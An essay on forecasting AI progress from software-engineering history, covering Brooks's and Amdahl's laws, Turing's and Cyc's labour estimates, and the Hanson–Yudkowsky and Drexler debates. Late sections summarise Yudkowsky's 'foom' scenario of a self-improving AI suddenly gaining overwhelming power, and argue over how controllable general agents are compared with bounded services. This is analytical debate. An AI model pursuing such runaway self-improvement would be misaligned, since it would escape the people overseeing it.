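# Forecasting AI development from the history of software engineering

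## Software regularities and how a forecast can use them

Records from decades of software projects show what large programs cost to build, how far extra staff speed up the work, and how the code ages. Some forecasters use these records to predict how AI will develop. Their forecasts date back to 1950, when Alan Turing estimated the labour needed to program a thinking machine, and extend to models from 2026 of AI systems that do AI research themselves.

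In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) makes one such forecast about coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Liang expects that as agents improve, people will spend less time on each piece of a project, but a project twice as large will still take them roughly twice as long. Liang expects this to change only when agents can handle the whole job unaided. Liang also expects the best size for a human team to shrink as its agents improve, because people who each produce more have more to coordinate.

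The reasoning starts from a task made up of E decisions. For some fraction ν of them (the Greek letter nu, for novelty) the agent cannot guess what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People must also check the agent's output, correct its errors and divide the work into pieces, and Liang assumes that each of these costs a fixed amount per decision: a, b and c. Total human effort H is then

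H = (ν + a + b + c) × E

A better agent lowers the numbers in the brackets, but H still grows in proportion to E unless all four reach zero. In Liang's simulations with 30% novel decisions, an ordinary agent left people with 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. A more capable agent that caught most of its own errors cut this to 0.36. In both cases, total effort grew in proportion to task size. Liang grants that this proportionality comes from the assumptions, so the simulations show what those assumptions imply and don't measure how real programmers work. Support for the forecast has to come from elsewhere, and Liang points to two patterns from the history of computing, Brooks's law and Amdahl's law.

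### How a software regularity differs from a physical law

A software regularity is a pattern seen across many software projects, such as effort growing faster than program size. Writers on software often call these patterns laws, though most are much weaker than the laws of physics. Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of large programs at IBM, explained that they are weaker because a program changes only when people decide to change it. Lehman (1979), in *On Understanding Laws, Evolution, and Conservation in the Large-Program Life Cycle*, still reported steady trends in about eight programs, which he attributed to inertia and feedback. Large organisations can change budgets and staff only by fractions, existing code limits what programmers can add, and an over-ambitious release introduces so many faults that the next one has to be modest.

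Patterns with causes like these hold for averages over years and cannot predict a single event. They can also stop holding. Lehman thought that managers who learned of his laws might act differently and so weaken them, and that better programming technology might make them obsolete, although he considered them safe to rely on "at least in our generation". That generation has passed, so anyone who extends a pattern from the 1970s into the 2030s needs a reason to think its causes still operate.

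### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers, in 1964 and 1965. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, put the total effort from 1963 to 1966 at about 5,000 person-years. The system came out late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. Brooks drew a rule from the experience, which he said was outrageously oversimplified: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

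Brooks gave two causes, training and communication. New people must be trained in the technology, the goals and the plan of work, and the effort of training them rises in proportion to their number. People must also communicate to coordinate their work. If every person's part must fit with every other person's, a team of n people has n(n−1)/2 pairs to coordinate. Five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so a team ten times as large has more than 120 times as many pairs. Brooks noted that some work, such as reaping wheat, can be done without talking, so doubling the number of workers halves the time.

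An example in the book shows how the delay arises. Three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. The manager adds two people to catch up. One of the original three spends a month training them, so three person-months go to work that was not in the estimate. Redividing the job from three parts into five also wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. At the end of the third month, the five people have one month left to do more than seven person-months of work, and the product is as late as if nobody had joined.

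The numbers in that example are invented. Brooks based the law on one very large system and his conversations with the managers of several others, and he presented no measurements from a set of projects. Researchers tested the law on project records only later.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against colleagues who hoped to gain speed by linking many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in production runs went on "housekeeping", the management of data, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to consist of sequential steps, which could not be divided among extra processors. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but would probably not cut it to a third. He therefore concluded that parallel processing could raise throughput to at most five to seven times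 the sequential rate.

His paper has no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that can be sped up, s is the factor by which that part gets faster, and S is the speed-up of the whole job, the old time divided by the new. If the job originally took one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p and the improved part takes p/s. However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). If housekeeping is 20% of the work, that limit is five, the lower end of Amdahl's range.

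The same arithmetic applies to people's work. Brooks's rule of thumb for a software schedule was one third planning, one sixth coding and one half testing. A tool that made coding instantaneous and changed nothing else would speed up such a project by a factor of only 1.2. If it also made testing instantaneous, the factor would be 3.

Unlike Brooks's law, the formula is plain algebra and holds for any job of fixed size. Its weak point as a forecasting tool is p, which someone has to measure or guess and which changes when people reorganise the work. The assumption of a fixed job also matters, because people with more processors often take on larger problems, in which the sequential part may be a smaller share of the work. Liang cites this counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law, from 1988. Forecasters use Amdahl's formula to calculate how far automation could speed up AI research, and much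 of their disagreement is about p.

### Lehman's laws

Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady studied what happened to OS/360 after its release. Two laws from this work matter for AI forecasts. The first is the law of continuing change. Lehman wrote that a program that people use and that reflects some part of the world "undergoes continuing change or becomes progressively less useful", until replacing it costs less than maintaining it. The second is the law of increasing complexity, by which a program under constant change grows more complex, and its structure worsens, unless someone works to prevent it.

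Lehman attributed continuing change in programs to changes in hardware, business and users' wishes. He attributed increasing complexity to the way organisations set goals. Managers ask for new functions by a certain date at a certain cost. They seldom ask for the code to be restructured, because restructuring brings no visible benefit, and each change leaves the program slightly more disordered. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, put maintenance at about 70% of US spending on programs in 1977.

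*A model of large program development* (Belady and Lehman, 1976) drew on only 21 sets of observations. Each recorded a release's date, the system's size in modules (separate units of code) and the number of modules programmers had to change. Belady and Lehman used the share of modules changed as a rough measure of complexity and fitted it with the curve 0.14 + 0.0012R², where R is the release number. The curve rises from 14% at the first release to 62% at the twentieth, so changes came to affect most of the system. Belady and Lehman called the measure inadequate and urged extreme care with so few data points.

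Belady and Lehman nonetheless used these trends to forecast. The time between OS/360 releases was lengthening along a fairly smooth curve, which they extended to produce what they described as very successful forecasts. A blog post, *Three books discuss three small data sets* (2019), counts only 19 releases in the data and concludes that the laws have not held up as more data became available. An earlier post on the same blog, *Lehman 'laws' of software evolution* (2019), objects that nobody can use the laws to make predictions and that they apply only to large systems that grow steadily. The OS/360 forecasts could still succeed because Belady and Lehman extended a curve for the same system they had measured, whereas the general laws give no rate at which another program will decay. Researchers have disputed the laws' validity for decades, and Herraiz (2013) reviews the debate.

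### Reference classes

A forecaster can also make a prediction without analyzing causes, by taking a base rate from a set of past cases, called a reference class. Brooks examined conventionally scheduled projects and found that few had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most ended up doing so. The manager of a similar new project would do better to plan for half than to trust the team's estimate. Brooks complained that managers of his day had little more than hunches to go on, and he urged the profession to publish its figures for productivity and errors.

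Choosing the reference class is the hard part. Brooks's rule of thumb was that making a program general, tested and documented enough for strangers to use triples its cost, and that making it work as a component of a larger system triples the cost again. By that rule, an estimate for a large commercial system based on programs people wrote for their own use would be too low by a factor of nine. The choice is harder still for AI, because it is unclear whether trained models belong in the same class as hand-written programs at all.

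### How training a model differs from writing a program

In ordinary programming, a person works out the rules and writes them down. If a payroll program miscalculates a tax, a programmer can look for the faulty lines and correct them.

The developers of an AI model write a program too, but a fairly short one that describes only the shape of a network and a procedure for adjusting it. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that use numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, which start as random values. For a language model, the training program takes a passage from a huge collection of text, has the network predict the next word or fragment of a word, and compares the prediction with the real one. It then calculates how each weight contributed to the error and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Large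 numbers of specialised chips repeat this over the whole collection for weeks or months. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers and on scored tasks. A model trained this way on broad data and used for many purposes is called a foundation model.

Training produces a file of weights. Nobody wrote the rules it embodies, and a developer who wants different behaviour can rarely find a line to edit. Instead, developers usually change the data, train the model further or give the finished model different instructions. The program, the data, the computing power and the researchers' time are therefore all inputs that matter, but a count of lines of code covers only the program.

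In *tl;dr*, software engineering researchers Kang and Shaw (2024) think that people exaggerate how much AI differs from ordinary software. They see the main novelty in collecting and cleaning very large datasets from sources that nobody controls. They argue that opacity has precedents, since programmers routinely rely on components whose code they have never read. This is a fair point about using a model as one part of a larger product, but it is weaker for repairs, because the author of an ordinary component could read its code and fix it.

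### Three ways into an AI forecast

Forecasters can apply patterns from software to AI on three grounds. An AI system is software, so it may age and become harder to change as other software does. AI research resembles software research, so past returns on software research may indicate future returns on AI research. AI agents work as programmers, so they may run into the same limits as human programmers. An analogy can hold on one of these grounds and fail on another. To test it, forecasters can identify the mechanism that produced the pattern in software and check whether it is present in AI development.

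If an AI system is treated as software under Lehman's laws, the cause of continuing change is clearly present, because the world changes after training ends and the weights do not update themselves. The law of increasing complexity less clearly applies. Lehman attributed growing complexity to repeated changes to the same code, and he contrasted this with other industries, which build a new product from a new design. Training the next model from random weights is closer to the practice in those industries, and it leaves the old model's disorder behind. But developers do not get the same fresh start with the code that prepares the data, runs the training and connects the model to its users.

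Amdahl's formula applies directly to AI research, since some steps will speed up less than others. One of these is testing an idea for a better model, which often requires a training run, and computing power for such runs is scarce. This bottleneck limits the pace of research however many researchers there are. Ordinary programming has only a weak counterpart to it, so records of programmers' productivity are a poor guide to its size.

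Agents already do a good deal of programming. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to a company figure reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's production codebase. Brooks's two causes apply differently to agents. Copies of one model share the same weights, so a new agent has the same general skills as the others and can read up on the project without taking an experienced colleague away from work for a month. But where each agent's work depends on every other's, there are as many pairs to coordinate as there would be with the same number of people.

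The same test applies to Liang's forecast. Its mechanism is that people must supply whatever the agent cannot guess, and that the agent does not get better at guessing during the task. Liang says the second condition is the most likely to fail. If an agent learned as it worked, so that the share of novel decisions fell in inverse proportion to the number already made, the effort of specifying the task would grow only with the logarithm of its size. Going from a thousand decisions to a million would roughly double that effort. Checking the output would still take time in proportion to its length, unless automatic tests could do the checking.

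## Estimates of the code and labour needed for a human-level AI

Software managers often estimate the labour a new program will take by guessing its size and dividing by what one programmer can write in a day. Several forecasters have approached human-level AI in much the same way, estimating how much code or knowledge the system would contain. Some also worked out how many people and years it would take to write.

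### Turing's sixty programmers

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He thought that building a machine to play it well was mainly a problem of programming. He based his estimate of the storage needed on the capacity of the brain, which was then thought to be between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits (bits). He favoured the lower values and believed that most of the capacity held visual memories. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10^9 bits, at least against a blind opponent. He put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits.

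Turing wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate the labour is

10^9 bits ÷ 10^3 bits per day = 10^6 working days

Turing divided this among "about sixty workers, working steadily through the fifty years". That makes 3,000 person-years of 333 working days each. At a more usual 250 days a year, the job would need eighty workers over the same fifty years.

A software manager would find Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years low. Turing assumed that no work would be thrown away and that each member of a team of sixty would work as fast as one person alone, although a team that size has 1,770 pairs of people to coordinate. If his daily rate covered only the writing of code, Brooks's rule that coding takes a sixth of the schedule would raise the total to 18,000 person-years. OS/360, which was only an operating system, took about 5,000. But the guess about the program's size affects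 the estimate far more than any of these corrections. At Turing's rate, 10^10 bits would take 30,000 person-years, and 10^15 bits would take three billion.

Turing wanted a faster method. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would therefore be easy to program. He thought the education would take about as much work as a human child's. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it.

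Turing also foresaw some of the difficulties. A teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the machine would also need to take instructions in some language. The teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it. Turing left open how much the programmers should put in at the start. They could keep the child machine as simple as possible, or build in a complete system of logical inference and fill most of the memory with definitions and propositions.

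### Cyc's estimates and what the project spent

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that people would write by hand in a formal language. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued in *CYC* that AI programs failed on problems their builders had not foreseen because the programs lacked general knowledge. They thought machine learning could not yet supply this knowledge, because a system learns new things by relating them to what it already knows.

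They based their labour estimate on a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. At what they considered a conservative rate of one paragraph per person per day, entering them all would take about 150 person-years, and they allowed roughly a decade. The team would also have to enter the unstated common sense needed to understand the articles. For example, to understand an article on coke, the fuel, readers need to know that people make things worth more than the materials they started from.

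The estimate assumed that this extra work would shrink. In autumn 1985 an average article required dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and his colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would settle at about 0.1 per article, and that staff would make most new entries by copying and editing similar ones. The Cyc team thus expected effort to grow more slowly than the system, whereas in software it usually grows faster. They acknowledged that they might have to reorganise the whole store if the need for new entries failed to fall.

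Lenat soon raised the estimate, though accounts differ on how far. The IT History Society gives his 1986 figure as 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, while other accounts give the same number of rules but at least 1,000 person-years. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the project had used about 100 person-years and that the team had entered about a million assertions by hand. Judged by its count of rules, the project was well ahead of plan, with four times the 1986 estimate for less than a third of even the lower labour figure.

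But Lenat himself pointed out that the count was a poor measure of progress. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations. The team wrote one general rule, that two occupations are usually unrelated unless one is a special case of the other, instead of about a million separate rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". A team that missed the general rule could have reported twice as many assertions without adding any knowledge.

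The plan depended on Cyc beginning to learn for itself. People would write a million assertions by hand, and from the mid-1990s Cyc would acquire the rest by reading and machine learning. In 1995 Lenat wrote that the project was approaching that point and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. But the work by hand continued. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still described people checking every assertion by hand, although some tools had sped up the process. An obituary, *Douglas B. Lenat*, puts the total at more than 2,000 person-years and 25 million rules. Liu, in *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, gives 30 million rules and a cost of $200 million. The labour came to about 13 times the 1985 estimate, and Liu's count of rules is 120 times the 1986 figure.

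Cyc did find some uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisation chart showed they had once sat next to each other. But staff still had to interview experts and feed in documents for each new customer. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. Marcus is more sympathetic to the project's purpose. He argues in *Doug Lenat 1950 2023* that researchers still have to get machines to represent and reason about common sense, even if by other means than Cyc's.

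A 13-fold overrun is a kind of failure software managers would recognise, but the worse problem was that nobody knew how many rules would be enough. The team passed a million rules without seeing the change it expected, so a correct estimate of the labour needed to write them would not have helped. A single project can't show whether more rules would have worked or whether hand-written logic was the wrong approach.

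### The genome as a limit on the brain's design

The size of the human genome allows an estimate with less guesswork, because genes carry the inherited instructions for building a brain and so should limit how much design it starts with. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which takes two bits to record because there are four kinds, for a total of 750 megabytes. The research group Epoch AI gives a lower figure of 400 megabytes and compares the genome with the brain's 100 trillion connections between neurons, which would fill 100 terabytes at one byte each. That is more than 100,000 times the genome's capacity, so the genome cannot store the strengths of the connections. Epoch AI concludes that it can specify only general features, such as the brain's layout, its learning method and some instincts, and that the rest must be learned during life.

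In 2010, the futurist Ray Kurzweil used this argument to estimate program size. He reckoned that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes and that about half of that described the brain. He equated those 25 million bytes with a million lines of code, which is well within the range of ordinary commercial software.

The biologist PZ Myers objected that the genome is not a blueprint of the brain. Genes make proteins, proteins interact with each other and with their surroundings, and a brain forms as cells divide, move and signal to one another in a developing body. No one could work out the brain from the 25 million bytes without understanding these processes. Kurzweil replied that he had claimed the genome limits how much design information the brain has before it begins to learn, not that the brain could be derived from the genome.

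A result from the theory of computation helps to separate the two positions. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program in language A that produces an object x, and K_B(x) the same for language B. Then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of an interpreter for B written in A, and is the same for every x. If B is the genetic code as a living cell reads it, c includes a simulation of the cell's chemistry, which could be very long. Myers's objection is strong against anyone who plans to grow a simulated brain from DNA, because that person has to supply c. It is weaker against an engineer who wants only the brain's methods of learning, because the same chemistry also builds livers, and a computer can run a learning method without it. For that engineer the genome is probably a generous upper limit, since much of it has nothing to do with the brain.

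But a limit on the program's length doesn't limit the labour needed to write it. At Turing's rate of 1,000 bits a day, typing 25 million bytes would take 600 person-years, less than a third of the labour that went into Cyc. The hard part is working out what to type. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to arrive at the brain's design, and we can't tell from the size of that design how much of the search people can skip.

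### Does short source code refute Hanson?

The economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc's approach in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued that people would have to code knowledge by hand until systems had enough of it to ask questions, read and learn for themselves. This fitted his broader view that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones.

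Modern machine learning looks like evidence against him. The program that trains a language model can be only a few hundred lines long, although it calls on large general-purpose libraries. If the programs stay short while the models improve, progress is not coming from adding hand-written content. Short programs would also make sudden jumps in ability more plausible. A few good ideas might be enough to finish a human-level learner that fitted into 500 lines, whereas a program of several gigabytes would probably improve through many small additions.

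One reply to Hanson is that the hours people spend adapting a system to each new field would be a better measure than lines of code. A programmer can make a trained model far larger by editing a single number, such as changing a network from 10 layers to 100. The size of the libraries doesn't settle the question either, because much of their code has nothing to do with any particular task. If a method that works for translation also works for images, as several have, adapting it takes few hours and Hanson's case is weaker.

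Even that measure has to include the work people put into training data and scored tasks, because that content is handmade too. Short programs are therefore good evidence against Hanson's expectation that people must type in most of a system's knowledge, but much weaker evidence against his view that progress needs many small contributions.

### Computing power, data and research staff

Turing, Lenat and Kurzweil all measured information, but their figures can be converted into labour estimates only if people have to write that information down. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, which is 6,500 times Turing's guess. Typing them at his speed would have taken about 19 million person-years, but Meta's computers calculated them in a matter of months.

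That calculation needed text and processing power. Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, using up to 16,000 specialised chips. A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out the corrections. For Llama 3.1 this gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

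Turing did not expect computing speed to be a problem. He thought that parts of the machines of his day worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and that this left a margin of safety. The margin might have been enough to run a program that people had written, but learning the program from examples takes vastly more computation. Training Llama 3.1 at a million operations a second, far faster than any computer of 1950, would take more than a trillion years.

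Meta disclosed the numbers of weights, tokens and chips for Llama 3.1. Developers of the most capable commercial models seldom disclose these figures, so outsiders have to estimate. By one estimate, training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, about 13 times as many as Llama 3.1.

Estimates for the brain are rougher still. Epoch AI assumes that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second, or 10^23 to 10^25 over the billion seconds before a person turns 30. By this estimate, leading AI systems already use more computation than a brain does, and they learn from much more data. Epoch AI infers that the brain must have better learning methods for the tasks at which people still outperform AI.

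Research staff look for better methods, and public figures on their labour are poorer than those on any other input. Meta's technical report on the Llama 3 models names several hundred contributors, but the list doesn't show how long each person worked. It also leaves out researchers elsewhere whose published ideas Meta used. An estimate in person-years, like those for Turing's program and for Cyc, would need to include both the time each contributor worked and the labour of those outside researchers. A forecast would also require an estimate of how much progress each further year of research produces.

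## Arguments from past software about generality and integration

Turing and Lenat based their labour estimates on how much a program would contain. But programs of the same size can take very different amounts of labour, because some must also be usable by people other than their author or fit into a larger system. If AI is similar, people will have to work slowly, combining many specialised parts into a system that can do almost anything. Since 2008, forecasters have argued about whether a few general methods could make most of that work unnecessary.

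### Brooks's ninefold cost

Brooks estimated a ninefold increase in effort, a factor of three for generality times three for integration, and used it to explain why companies had not replaced their industrial teams with pairs of programmers in garages. The teams reported about 1,000 program statements a year, and any programmer could write faster than that alone. Brooks argued that the pair and the team make different things. The pair makes a program that its authors can run on their own machine. For strangers to run, repair and extend it, programmers have to make it accept a wide range of inputs, test it at the edges of that range and document it thoroughly.

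To fit a program into a larger system, programmers must make its inputs and outputs match precisely defined interfaces, keep it within set limits on memory and computer time, and test it with the other components in all expected combinations. Ten components that can each be in two states have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Brooks therefore thought that integration could more than triple the work in a system with many components.

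Brooks gave no data for either factor. Multiplying them also assumes that the two kinds of work don't overlap, although both include testing. In *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, a later chapter that restates the book's claims, Brooks described those claims as facts and rules of thumb from experience and hoped that readers would measure them. Paul McLellan, who as a student heard Brooks give a seminar at Cambridge around the time the book came out, recalled in 2020 that Brooks already thought both factors should have been five, for a total of 25. One listener's memory after 45 years is weak evidence, as is the original estimate. The rule is a reasonable warning that generality and integration take much more work, but it is a poor guide to how much more.

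Brooks also meant something narrow by generality. He would call a payroll program general if any company could use it, even though it only did payroll. People who forecast AI usually mean the ability to do many different tasks. Even if his factor of three in cost applied to that kind of generality, a general program would cost less than separate ones once it replaced more than three of them. Forecasters need to know how fast cost rises with the number of tasks, which Brooks did not estimate.

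### Hanson's case for many small parts

Hanson, who was an AI researcher before he became an economist, thinks it rises a lot. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), he took ordinary software as his reference class. He argued that, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to be different, forecasters should look at the software advances of the past half-century and ask how widely each insight applied and how much advantage it gave its developers.

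In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, Hanson claimed that most of the value of what people learn at school, or of what helps a company do its work, lies in a large number of specific tools. In his view, general tools are individually valuable, but there are few of them and they make up a small share of the total. He expects intelligence to be the same, with a capable mind containing many tools, none of them fully general.

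From this he infers that progress comes in small pieces. Suppose that one tool accounts for a share w of a system's value and that an innovation improves the tool by a fraction g. The whole system then improves by

w × g

Doubling the value of a tool that accounts for 1% of total value raises the total by only 1%. Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large steps, and he thinks past innovation was not very lumpy. He cites the best locomotives since about 1800, whose speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly. He also cites academic papers, since the most cited ones in every field receive a small fraction of all citations. Large ideas usually need many small ones before they are useful, which spreads their effects over time.

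The evidence from citations is weaker than the evidence from locomotives. Citations count how often researchers mention a paper, and a paper that made a system ten times better won't necessarily get ten times the citations. Hanson notes that the distribution is the same in every field, even in mathematics, where people tend to think that a few powerful results account for most of the progress. That uniformity could come from academics' habits as easily as from how innovation works.

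Hanson's last premise is that a single mental task uses many parts of the brain, so improving one part does little for the whole. He expects AI systems with a wide scope to need a lot of internal structure too, and he considers it a beginner's error to think that large unstructured software is easy to build. He concludes that people will build powerful AI gradually, from many parts, and that rivals will have time to copy or buy each advance. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

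The chance that AI arrives unexpectedly early also depends on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in large leaps rather than small steps. If AI required one unpredictable leap with an average wait of 200 years, it would have a 0.5% chance of arriving in any given year and about a 2.5% chance of arriving within five years. If it required thousands of small steps, and researchers had taken many decades to complete the first half, the chance that they would finish within the next five years would be far lower.

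In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, suggested to Hanson that a few insights might produce a learning method, which might then build the complicated system. The finished AI could have as many parts as Hanson expects without people having made them one at a time. This is compatible with his premises about tools and structure but not with his conclusion about speed, which requires the parts to arrive slowly. Most of the later dispute is about whether they must.

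### Architecture and content

Hanson distinguishes a system's architecture, which is hard to change without changing the rest of the system, from its content, which is easy to add to. In Cyc, the formal language and the methods of inference were architecture, and the millions of rules were content. He thinks most improvement comes from content, and he expects an architecture to decay eventually if people keep modifying it, as other software does.

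Hanson formed this view while reading papers by other researchers, who often presented a new architecture as a diagram of boxes and credited it with their system's success. He suspected that the good systems were good because their builders had done a lot of work to fill in the boxes.

In the AI Impacts interview, he proposed building systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort to measure how much each factor contributes to performance. A first comparison would need only four systems, covering two architectures at two levels of effort. If the better architecture improved performance by 10%, it would be worth having but would hardly affect when powerful AI arrives. If it improved performance a hundredfold, a team that found such an architecture could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

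In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models called transformers, varying their shape, size and amount of training. Shape made little difference. A network with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the prediction error of one with 48 narrower layers and about as many weights. They also trained an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. It predicted words near the start of a passage as well as a transformer did but did worse on later words, where there was more earlier text to use.

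These results support Hanson's view about the details of a design but are evidence against his view about the choice between designs. Switching to transformers, a single architectural change, improved almost every kind of language model. But Kaplan and his colleagues varied computing power and data, whereas Hanson meant the effort people put into filling out a system. A fair version of his test would also count the hours engineers spend preparing data and adjusting the training.

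### Yudkowsky's case for a few large steps

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that past innovation is a poor reference class for AI because it left the innovators' brains unchanged. His main evidence was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are three to four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago, yet humans have built cities and gone to the Moon. He inferred that small changes to the design of a mind can greatly increase what it can do.

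Yudkowsky also argued that an AI system able to improve its own program would become better at making the next improvement, whereas people who invent a better tool still have the same brains with which to invent the next one. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. That was enough for the reaction to double every two minutes, but at slightly less than 1 it would have died out. He thought AI could cross a similar threshold in a single project and go from modest ability to overwhelming power in weeks or less. He doubted that other projects could keep up by exchanging parts, since knowledge stored in one AI design would be of little use in another. The debaters called this scenario "foom".

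Hanson attributes human success to culture. He thinks a person who grew up without it would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee, and that our ancestors gained their advantage when they could copy one another well enough for discoveries to accumulate. This required somewhat better observation, finer control of the hands and more precise speech. He says close study has found much the same architecture in human and chimpanzee brains.

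That reply partly supports Yudkowsky, because modest improvements crossed a threshold and had enormous consequences. It supports Hanson on speed and concentration, because culture took many thousands of years to build up and was the work of whole populations. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that a large community of AIs that could communicate and specialise might also advance quickly in this way, which would mean fast progress without a single runaway system.

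Hanson also answers the argument from short programs. An ordinary program may have 100,000 lines and spend 90% of its time on 100 of them. In a brain, where everything runs at once, the equivalent of those 100 lines would fill 90% of the volume. Someone who understood that volume might believe they had found a simple algorithm for intelligence when they had explained only a thousandth of the program.

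Yudkowsky and Hanson both later looked for evidence in the board game Go. In 2017 the company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself without studying human games. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this favoured his side, because a fairly simple design had succeeded without knowledge from human play. Hanson accepts that the original AlphaGo was a lump, or unusually large advance, but no larger than others in the past 70 years of computing. He cites an analysis that found its playing strength was ahead of the trend over time but on trend for the computing power it used. Neither point settles much, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play millions of games. A method that masters such a game may still need many additions before it can run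 a business.

### Drexler's many services

Like Hanson, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expected AI to consist of many parts, but he reasoned from the tasks that customers want done rather than from the size of innovations. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a system that does a bounded job, such as translating a text or recognising a face. In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, including those that develop new services, so no single system has to be able to do everything.

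The forecast extends two principles of software engineering, modularity and abstraction. Modularity means dividing a system into parts so that changing one requires few changes to the others. Abstraction lets programmers use a part without knowing how it works. Drexler wrote that these principles "can and will scale" to AI systems far more capable than people.

If a hospital wanted a system to plan its staff rotas, then in Drexler's model one service would discuss the request with the managers and suggest designs, others would build and test the system, and rival services would look for faults. Once the hospital was using it, developers would collect its mistakes and release a better version. The rota planner would never need to be able to improve itself. Learning would happen centrally, using the experience of every copy, so N copies could gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the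 time, just as a thousand self-driving cars collect a year of driving in about nine hours.

Drexler doubted that developers would do better by training one network on everything. He asked what inputs, outputs and measure of success could train a single system to converse, drive and do AI research well. Researchers were then struggling to get networks to transfer skills even between similar video games. He also thought that broad abilities work best when they draw on focused ones. A car that has learned only from roads may not expect a child to run after a ball, because this is rare on roads and common in playgrounds. It would do better with a separate model of human behaviour trained in many settings. He also cited translation networks that learn to divide their work among internal "experts" as evidence for specialisation.

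The example of the child can also support the opposite forecast. It shows that knowledge from playgrounds is useful on roads, which is a reason to train on both. It doesn't show whether the shared knowledge should sit in a separate part or in the network that drives the car.

Drexler both predicted and recommended this path. He thought that systems with bounded tasks would be easier to control than one agent with broad goals, and that developers would lose little by building only these. He thought such an agent was possible, and warned that good AI services would make it easier to build.

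### The critics and Hanson's reply

Hanson collected three critics' objections in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah cited the history of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers in image recognition and language processing once built separate stages by hand, then got better results from end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from raw input to final output. Shah expected services to come first, because structured approaches need less computing power, but he thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once developers could make one.

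Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected that many complex tasks can't be split into separate parts. If many services need the same abilities, merging them may be more efficient than building those abilities again in each. Combining services for an unfamiliar job would require a broad understanding of the world, so any system that combined them would already be quite general. Ngo also thought that developers would lose a lot of performance if they insisted that people understand what every part does and how the parts connect.

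Peter McCluskey was more sympathetic to Drexler. He agreed that modularity usually makes software easier to develop but thought it mattered less in machine learning. He considered the example of finding a cure for cancer. Under Drexler's plan, people would divide the problem into narrower goals and check that each was safe, which might take hours or months longer than giving the whole job to one agent. McCluskey had not found a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong reason to prefer the agent, but he thought this one was close enough to be unsettling.

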